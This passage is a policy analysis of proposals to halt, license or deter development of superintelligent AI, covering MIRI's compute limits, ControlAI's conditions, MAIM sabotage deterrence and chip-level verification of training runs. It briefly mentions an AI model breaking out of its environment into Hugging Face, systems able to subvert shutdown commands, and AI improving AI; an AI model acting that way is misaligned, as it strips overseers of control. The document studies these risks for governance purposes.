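The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much stricter. It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors then only have to establish what was trained and how.

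The limits are:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** no training.
- **Above 10^23 FLOP:** no further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** new training only with the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, using techniques from an approved list.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** no restrictions on training.

MIRI's limit for new models, 10^24 FLOP, is a thousandth of Aguirre's. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, working at half their peak speed, would take nearly eight months to reach Aguirre's limit but less than six hours to reach MIRI's. The EU presumes systemic risk only at ten times that level. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded MIRI's limit. Under MIRI's proposal, people could keep using these models but would need a special exemption to train successors on the same scale.

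Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They set the limit on training computation low because the safe level is unknown and training keeps getting more efficient. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP today (3^4 = 81).

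The draft therefore restricts research as well. The restrictions cover methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or drastically cut the computation required, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training outside monitored facilities. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that the treaty's technical body banned. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. But the draft would restrict a method for training general models with a tenth of the computation, even though it would be as useful to a hospital as to a rogue laboratory.

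The draft might also miss something important by concentrating on training. It does so because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That assumption now looks doubtful because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. Scher and colleagues had warned that delay would require controls on running models, and that these controls would be more invasive.

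The proposed conditions for ending the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus on methods for aligning superintelligence, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the other parties could use that time to remove that country's capacity to build superintelligence.

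### ControlAI's "A Narrow Path"

ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, published *A Narrow Path* as a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. National laws and institutions would come first, followed by international bodies to stop rivalry between countries from undoing them. Researchers would meanwhile develop a science of measuring intelligence and building AI that people can control. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists the plan's four safety conditions:

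1. No AI improves other AI.
2. No AI is capable of breaking out of its environment.
3. No AI is "unbounded", which roughly means that its developers can't say in advance where its abilities end.
4. No AI has enough general intelligence to reach a superhuman level.

These conditions relate more directly to the danger than a count of operations does. The ban on AI improving AI would cover the specialised research system in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. The condition on breaking out would have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July.

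But they are harder to apply. If a chatbot fixes a bug in AI training software, an AI has arguably helped to improve an AI. One reader of *A Narrow Path* commented that this condition would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it applied only to "found systems", meaning systems that people discover through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. This limit exempts ordinary software, but another reader asked whether the condition still covered ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI. It presumably does, since developers train all such models by optimisation.

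ControlAI's campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, includes a ban on the "deliberate development of superintelligence". A company that sincerely thought it was building an office assistant would not violate this ban. ControlAI also wants to prohibit certain dangerous capabilities, which would cover some unintentional development. MIRI's draft covers unintentional development because its limits apply whatever the developer intended.

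### The same system under four bans

| | The Statement | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System covered** | Superintelligence | AI above the caps, and AGI without a safety guarantee | Superintelligence, and any AI above the training limits | AI that fails any of four conditions |
| **Trigger** | Not stated | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^24 FLOP, or banned research | For example, an AI improves another AI |
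| **Duty** | Do not develop it | Do not train or run it | Do not train it or do the research | Do not build it |
| **Who checks** | Not stated | National regulators, then an international agency | A joint technical body, the US and China | National, then international institutions |
| **After a breach** | Not stated | Court orders, damages and criminal penalties | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | A kill switch held by the developer or computing provider |
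| **When it ends** | Scientific consensus and public support | Countries agree to lift the cap | A record of success in alignment and other conditions | After at least 20 years |

The hypothetical AI used earlier to compare definitions is better than anyone at mathematics and coding, works alone for days and matches ordinary professionals at most other desk work. If training it took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, MIRI's draft would forbid it regardless of its capabilities, but Aguirre's caps would not. Its developer could even argue that it belongs in tier 2, since "strong" intelligence in a general system requires expert performance across a broad range of tasks. *A Narrow Path* would forbid it once it began improving other AI. The Statement would probably allow it because the AI is superhuman at only a few things, even though those skills are the most useful for building a superintelligence.

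### Whether rivals would stop

The most common objection is that careful countries would stop while others carried on. Proponents largely agree that stopping alone is futile. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Their proposed treaty is meant to begin with the United States and China and use trade, security benefits and sanctions to bring in other countries.

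Aguirre argues that a race to superintelligence has no winner, because a country that built it first would either lose control of it or frighten its rivals into attacking. If both sides understood this, each would want to stop. But this argument depends on governments sharing his view of control. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would expect an enormous advantage from building one, and so would have a good reason to cheat on a halt.

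MIRI's draft borrows heavily from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so by their standard a treaty with four failures would have failed completely.

A ban could reduce the risk of extinction even if someone might break it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 10% if superintelligence is built now, 2% if it is built after a long halt, and 20% if a secret project breaks the ban, because that project would have less outside help and more reason to hurry. If the ban has a 30% chance of failing in this way, the total risk is 7.4% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20%), and if it has a 50% chance, the total is 11%. The ban reduces the risk only if its chance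 of failure is below about 44%. The dispute about rivals is therefore partly about how well inspectors could detect cheating.

### The benefits forgone

A ban would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. Aguirre replies that people can get nearly all of them from "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of his three properties or stays firmly under human control. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth without anything bigger.

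If some benefits require superintelligence, Aguirre thinks humanity can collect them later, whereas it cannot undo a catastrophe. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". His claim that "almost everyone" would still share in the rewards holds for a short delay. It is much less convincing for MIRI's halt, which could last decades, because many people who are ill or old today would die before it ended.

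The drawbacks of a limit also depend on where it is set. Aguirre's caps would have allowed every model that existed when he wrote. MIRI's caps would stop companies from training new general models of a size that was already common, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that beneficial capabilities would be lost. They still prefer that loss to a 10% chance of extinction, but a reader who thinks the risk is one in a million could reasonably disagree.

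### Powers that governments could abuse

To enforce a ban, governments would have to monitor data centres and, in MIRI's version, researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might put the most powerful technology in history under the control of between one and ten people. Their draft protects whistleblowers and limits surprise inspections to 20 a year in each country.

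That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is far off or impossible, the surveillance would guard against a danger that isn't real. Aguirre's scheme is less intrusive, since it applies mainly to a few large companies and does not have to give inspectors access to the data or models. But he expects it to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips as hardware improves.

The treaty's most alarming provision would allow a member to sabotage or bomb another country's facilities on credible evidence that the country was building superintelligence or was about to. Members could use force only as a last resort, except in emergencies, and never to seize territory or change a government. They would agree not to treat a permitted strike as aggression, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not be bound by that agreement. An executive council, initially the United States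 and China, would review each strike. Because the council would act only by consensus, either country could block a finding against itself.

### Whether superintelligence is too vague to ban

It is unfair to imprison people for violating a ban if nobody can tell what it prohibits. This is a strong objection to a ban that depends on a phrase such as "exceeds human intelligence", which is hard to define for the same reasons as AGI. The objection is much weaker against a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, because that threshold is a specific number.

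MIRI's draft uses a definition of superintelligence to state its purpose and numerical limits to decide individual cases. This is the most workable answer to the lack of a standard definition, but the limits are themselves hard to choose, because a lower limit gives more protection but also forbids more useful work.

*A Narrow Path* sets conditions that describe the danger better than a numerical threshold does, but an inspector would need a test for each one. For example, to enforce a ban on AI that can break out of its environment, someone has to decide how secure that environment must be.

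### The campaign for a ban in 2026

In March Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Construction is easy to detect, but the bill would also block computing for harmless uses and would not limit what AI systems are trained in existing data centres. Axios noted that opposition to data centres had united Sanders with the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

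In July the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, published a more gradual plan. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a verified deal in which the United States and China ban runaway improvement of AI by AI, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's writers, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

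Sanders and Casar have not consistently described the system their bill would ban. Their official summary includes AI that only matches people, whereas their earlier press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". A hypothetical AI that only matches people at most desk work could therefore be banned under the summary but not under the press release. The ban described in the press release also covers systems that can subvert shutdown commands, whereas under the summary a new federal agency would supervise the removal of that ability.

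Unlike the 2025 Statement, the bill would make the ban permanent. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until the agency had set safety rules, but the summary gives no threshold for "advanced". Companies that broke the rules would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

The bill appeared during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. That same day, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act before "another warning shot". Most leaders in New York asked for less than a prohibition. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which rules out MIRI's treaty while that remains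 American policy.

Aguirre himself demanded that week that governments license AI, impose liability, exclude unsafe companies from markets, and halt "the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement". Because self-improvement is a precursor to superintelligence, governments could adopt a halt to it without agreeing on what superintelligence is.

Two prominent moves at the end of November also stopped short of a ban. Anthropic's pause on releases does not in itself prevent the company from training new models, and someone hoping to build a controllable superintelligence could endorse Andy Burnham's principle of human control.

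## Choosing the duty: proposals to license, supervise or deter

Governments that don't want to ban advanced AI can decide who may build it and on what conditions. The main proposals are national licensing, an international agency, a joint international laboratory, and deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Each proposal needs an event that triggers action. Misjudging that event might lead to a few weeks of paperwork under national licensing, or to a war under deterrence.

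| Design | What triggers action | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| National licensing | A developer plans to train or release a covered model | A regulator approves, refuses or sets conditions |
| International agency | A country or company does something the agency's rules cover | The agency inspects, certifies or calls governments together |
| Joint laboratory | Someone outside the laboratory does work reserved for it | Member states stop them |
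| Deterrence | A state comes to believe that a rival's project threatens its survival | It disrupts or destroys the project |

### National licensing

A licensing system for AI could have two stages, just as a drug company needs one permission to test a new medicine on people and another to sell it. Before training, the developer would tell a regulator how much computing it planned to use and how it would contain the model and protect it from theft. The regulator might approve the plan on condition that the model had no live internet access. After training, the developer would apply for a second licence to release the model, submitting the model and its test results. The regulator could refuse, restrict the model to certain customers, or withdraw the licence later if something went wrong.

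A government can recognise both training and release if the law defines training by the compute it uses, because the developer knows in advance that it is about to do either. A licence for "training an AGI" would be harder to apply because AGI has no standard definition. Licensing only training and release would still miss a company that trained a model legally, never released it, and used it for months to automate its own research. A licensing law would therefore need a third stage for large-scale use inside the company.

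Licensing is attractive mainly because the company has to persuade an official before the danger arises. Under an ordinary safety law, officials have to find a violation, often after the harm, which is too late if the harm is permanent. The drawbacks of licensing are delay and the power it gives to whoever grants the licences. In the United States, a president could not lawfully create such a system alone. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the administration would need authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without it. Even with a statute, the responsible agency would have to write detailed rules through a slow procedure, and its tests could be out of date by the time the rules took effect.

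A national licence also stops at the border. If one country's regulator refuses a model, a developer in another country may build something similar.

### An agency like the nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sets safety standards for nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can work with quantities, such as the eight kilograms of plutonium that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb, and plutonium is the same substance in every country. If a state breaks its agreement with the agency, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

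The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers led by Jerome Glenn, has studied several ways to govern AGI. Under one, a developer would have to prove in an audit that its system was safe before getting a national licence, which a UN agency would certify. Another would place the most powerful AI chips in a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, with equal access for every country that joined the treaty.

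Glenn also chaired the expert panel that reported in May 2025 to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents that can advise but not legislate. The panel's report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, made four recommendations:

1. A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and warn governments.
2. An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy.
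3. UN members would negotiate a framework convention on AGI.
4. The UN would study whether an AGI agency was feasible.

The observatory could start work without an agreed definition by publishing results under several and leaving governments to debate them. Certification and the convention would soon need one. The IAEA rarely has to argue over what counts as plutonium, but a country that had signed a convention on AGI could truthfully report that none of its laboratories was building one by choosing a definition that excluded their work.

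An agency could instead count chips, as the option of supervised computing centres implies. Inspectors can find chips, but the same chips can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous model. A count would show only who had the means to train a dangerous one, so the agency would still need to know what people were doing with the chips.

### A joint laboratory

A more ambitious idea is for governments to develop advanced AI together. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Member states would contribute money, chips and researchers, share the benefits, and supervise the work through a common board. The board could stop a project whenever its safety evidence looked weak. It would not have to decide whether the system was an AGI, or fear that another member would get ahead.

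That last advantage exists only if nobody else is doing the same work. CERN has no monopoly on physics, and an AI laboratory without a monopoly would add another competitor to the race. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) therefore proposes a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would prohibit all other advanced development, while narrow AI would remain legal.

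The exclusive version therefore bans advanced work outside the laboratory, which raises the usual difficulty of defining what is forbidden. A government would have to recognise when a private company's work became "advanced" enough to belong in the laboratory. It could use a compute limit for this, as the proposals to prohibit or halt AI development do. The laboratory would also hold the most powerful models in one place, so a single theft, or one faction's takeover of the board, would be far more serious than at one company among several.

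An early precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mention a CERN for AI only in passing and say it has interested policymakers less than a national "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They think such a project would be dangerous because rivals could see it by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed.

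### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence alone, because a rival that controlled it could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They expect states to threaten to disable such projects, and each state to hold back because its own project is vulnerable.

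They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The two work differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, before the rival finishes its system. The attacks would start small and get worse:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and get into their phones and offices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil a training run, or make chips fail more often.
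3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those sites.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off is already the default, because large data centres are hard to hide and nobody can currently protect one above ground from a hypersonic missile. To make it more stable, they propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. States would also allow inspections, to prevent attacks on sites that only run chatbots. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing trade secrets.

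They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, partly because armed forces want the hazardous abilities that are supposed to trigger it. They argue that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would leave each side suspecting the other of secret work. They intend the stand-off to allow time for verification measures that would let states develop more capable AI safely, not to last for decades.

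### When would a rival act?

Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect an attack if *any* rival thinks the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. Because the trigger is a rival's belief, the most nervous rival sets the threshold in practice, and the developer may not know what that threshold is.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the usual definition of superintelligence, which covers nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument with a different definition, AI that exceeds human ability in all strategically important domains. A system that beat everyone at designing weapons, breaking into computers and doing AI research, but wrote mediocre novels and gave poor legal advice, might meet Delaney's definition but not the usual one. Two defence ministries using different definitions could therefore read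 the same intelligence file and disagree about whether a rival was close to superintelligence.

Suppose that in January AI does 60% of the research at a leading American company without human help, and that the share rises by five percentage points a month. Chinese planners have decided to launch a cyberattack at 80%, which the company reaches in May. American officials assume that China will act only at full automation, which would come in September. Because the attack comes four months before they thought anything would trigger it, they may respond as if it were unprovoked. The planners could also act too late. If they waited for full automation, but the American lead had become overwhelming in July, their attack would come two months late.

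Even states that shared a definition would have to judge projects from incomplete evidence. Imagine that one large project in twenty is secretly automating its research, and that a spy agency flags 90% of those but also 10% of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 secret automators and 95 ordinary projects, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. If inspections cut the false alarms to 1% of ordinary projects, only about one-sixth of alarms would be false. Inspections therefore seem close to essential for MAIM, and a state that refused them would be much more likely to be attacked by mistake.

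### The reply to the critics

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line. Everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened, but AI improves gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a similar assumption behind any plan to stop AI by force, that there is a level of progress outsiders can detect while they still have time to intervene.

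Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that a rival would not know what to avoid if threats were based on "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'". They prefer to draw the red line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves.

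They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. They add the usual comparison with laws that rely on vague words. States could start with an ambiguous threat and clarify it through talks. If the talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

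Some of this is convincing, since a developer who doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well away from it. But the comparison with law leaves out the judge. When two people disagree about what is "reasonable", a court decides, usually after the event and with a chance to appeal. Nobody would have that role between two nuclear powers in the hours before a strike. The power grid is also an easier case, because everybody notices a blackout.

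Covert sabotage is hard to use as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. But the developer may then fix what looks like a bug and carry on, without learning that a rival has objected. A state that wants to send a warning has to give up some secrecy, and therefore some protection from retaliation.

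Recursion is a better red line than AGI or superintelligence because it is an activity, which spies might observe. But its boundary is still unclear. Delaney notes that a country could increase its computing and automation in small steps, none of which would give a rival an obvious reason to intervene. A foreign analyst who read Anthropic's two statements in November, one about its research as a whole and one about its newest model, could have concluded either that the company had crossed that line or that it had not.

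The speed of a recursion matters as well. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that one could run its course in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let states agree to draw lines earlier, with a wider margin. If spies needed two months to confirm a recursion and the armed forces needed another month to prepare an attack, a six-month recursion would leave time to act, but a two-month one would be over before the attack was ready.

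### Would the threat work?

Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability, with the United States in the lead and China threatening sabotage:

- China expects the United States to strip it of nearly all its power if the Americans alone develop superintelligence (70%).
- Given that, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

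The product is about 25%. Delaney acknowledges that these are one analyst's guesses, but they help to show how much the missing red line matters. If an agreed line made Chinese action certain, the product would rise only to 42%, because China might still fail to see the danger in time and the United States might still refuse to give way.

RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined country, since stopping its own project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if it failed to deter. The country would have to spend money on defences, and it might choose less risky methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. They add that the pursuit of superintelligence will create a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so critics should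 compare MAIM with an unregulated race rather than with peace.

That comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that MAIM is the safer of the two. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, expects it to slow progress rather than stop it for good. It also warns that if developers became very good at resisting hackers, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Better security against thieves, which nearly every other safety proposal recommends, would therefore weaken the mildest forms of deterrence. Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might want, but a supporter who also fears terrorists with stolen models has reason to want stronger cybersecurity.

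### American supervision without a definition

The United States has something like licensing, although its government says it has none. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at breaking into computers. In response, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

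The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. Given how long METR's tests usually take, 30 days is enough for some serious testing but not for repeating much of it. The order includes an express statement that it creates no mandatory licence.

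This trigger is narrow and unrelated to AGI. A model that was excellent at AI research or biology but poor at hacking might never be covered. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, but companies then have to ask whether their models are covered, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors alike. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order rules out an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the one for American medicines, while building the benchmark such a regulator would need.

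On 12 June, seven weeks before the benchmark was due, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic sold to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", though it accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models.

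The legal basis was doubtful too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains that export rules fit poorly, because a model's future answers don't exist yet and the department itself holds that potential access to them is not an export. Officials might have listed the model itself as a controlled item, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025.

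On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that officials had approved a wider launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner recounts these events and argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes a company that doesn't cooperate. He made the case again in October in the legal journal Lawfare. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

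Conner's two articles count as one opinion, and the Center is a progressive advocacy body with little sympathy for Trump. But in June *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The description seems accurate. A company shows officials its model, they object or approve, and the company adjusts the release. The process lacks the protections that make a licence tolerable to the applicant, such as published criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal.

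The American government began supervising two of the most advanced developers within weeks, without a definition of AGI. Because there was no public threshold, it was impossible to tell whether the supervision was about safety. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since February. The Center for American Progress imagines a future in which officials give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

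Another weakness of the arrangement for preventing loss of control is that it applies to a model's release but sets no conditions for training the model or using it inside the company.

### International talks

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. The number of countries had reached 21 by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and Aguirre later counted 22. The original signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

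The Call asks companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. It doesn't say who would make the testing mandatory. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

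The Call does not name those thresholds. A future institution would have to choose the capabilities, the tests, the passing scores and the people who announce that a model has crossed a threshold. The vagueness is less dangerous here than under MAIM, because a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary meeting rather than an attack on a data centre. The institution could therefore set its thresholds low and accept frequent false alarms. If it set none, each government could decide for itself whether a meeting was needed, and the country with the most advanced developer would have the least reason to agree to one.

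*Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that in a further declaration, made in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

Britain hopes to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. The "Manchester Compact" that Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November has four guardrails, as the Prime Minister's Office lists them:

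1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third could become legal duties fairly easily. The first describes a result that the AI Security Institute has warned nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Depending on how strictly it is read, it could prohibit the most advanced systems for now or permit any system with an off switch. The proposal names no threshold and doesn't say which models it covers, though the institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

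The largest obstacle is American policy. Trump rejected international governance of AI at the UN in September, and the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the Compact or reduce it to a statement of good intentions. So far Burnham has not asked for a new international body, which may make his proposal easier for Washington to accept than the institution in the Finland–Norway Call. If the Americans still refuse, the other countries could require the same tests before a model enters their markets. That would give them some influence over what American companies sell, but very little over what those companies run in their laboratories.

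## Checking compliance and enforcing the rule

A limit on training, a licence or a treaty works only if someone outside an AI company can find out what its computers are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures that developers reported, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

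### What an outsider can observe

New chips are the easiest thing to count because so few companies are involved in making them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments with access to these companies' factories could record every new chip and track it to its buyer.

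Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

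A register goes out of date when an owner resells or moves a chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. They think all of these checks are feasible within about a year. To check a chip's location, servers in known places can send it signals and time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another device reply in the chip's place, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

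Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but smaller ones are harder to spot. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images and found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, but none below. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also inconclusive, because a steady 10-megawatt load could come from a paper mill.

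None of this shows whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Cloud companies know a little more, since their billing records show who rented how many chips and for how long. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its power use and network traffic. Ansari cites 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their training. Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Employees may reveal, through interviews or whistleblower programmes, what instruments miss, though a small project with loyal staff might have nobody willing to talk.

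### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes the best-known scheme for checking what chips have been doing (Chinchilla is an AI model). The scheme is meant to let inspectors confirm that a developer has not carried out a forbidden training run, without seeing the developer's data or models. It depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. Even a small change to a file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.

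1. Governments track each AI chip from the factory and keep a directory of owners.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of the copy. Training constantly changes the model, so this snapshot captures one moment in its history.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and saved versions of the model. Inspectors receive only the hashes of these files.
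4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
5. The developer has to explain each snapshot with a matching transcript. It loads the real files onto a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. These computers check the files against the hashes, repeat a few stretches of the training and confirm that the results are nearly the same.
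6. The same computers test whether the run broke the rule, for instance by using too much compute or by producing a model that scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities.

As in a financial audit, refusing to cooperate would itself suggest guilt.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a single snapshot can expose the whole run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month (1 − e^(−3)). A randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run with a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and the chance of catching it with n inspections is:

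1 − (1 − 0.285)^n

Seven inspections give a 90% chance. If the run uses only 3,000 chips, the same chance takes 80 inspections.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect any training run of around 10^25 FLOP, anywhere in the world, within a month of its end. For comparison, the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumed ten million chips, and twice as many chips would require about twice as many inspectors.

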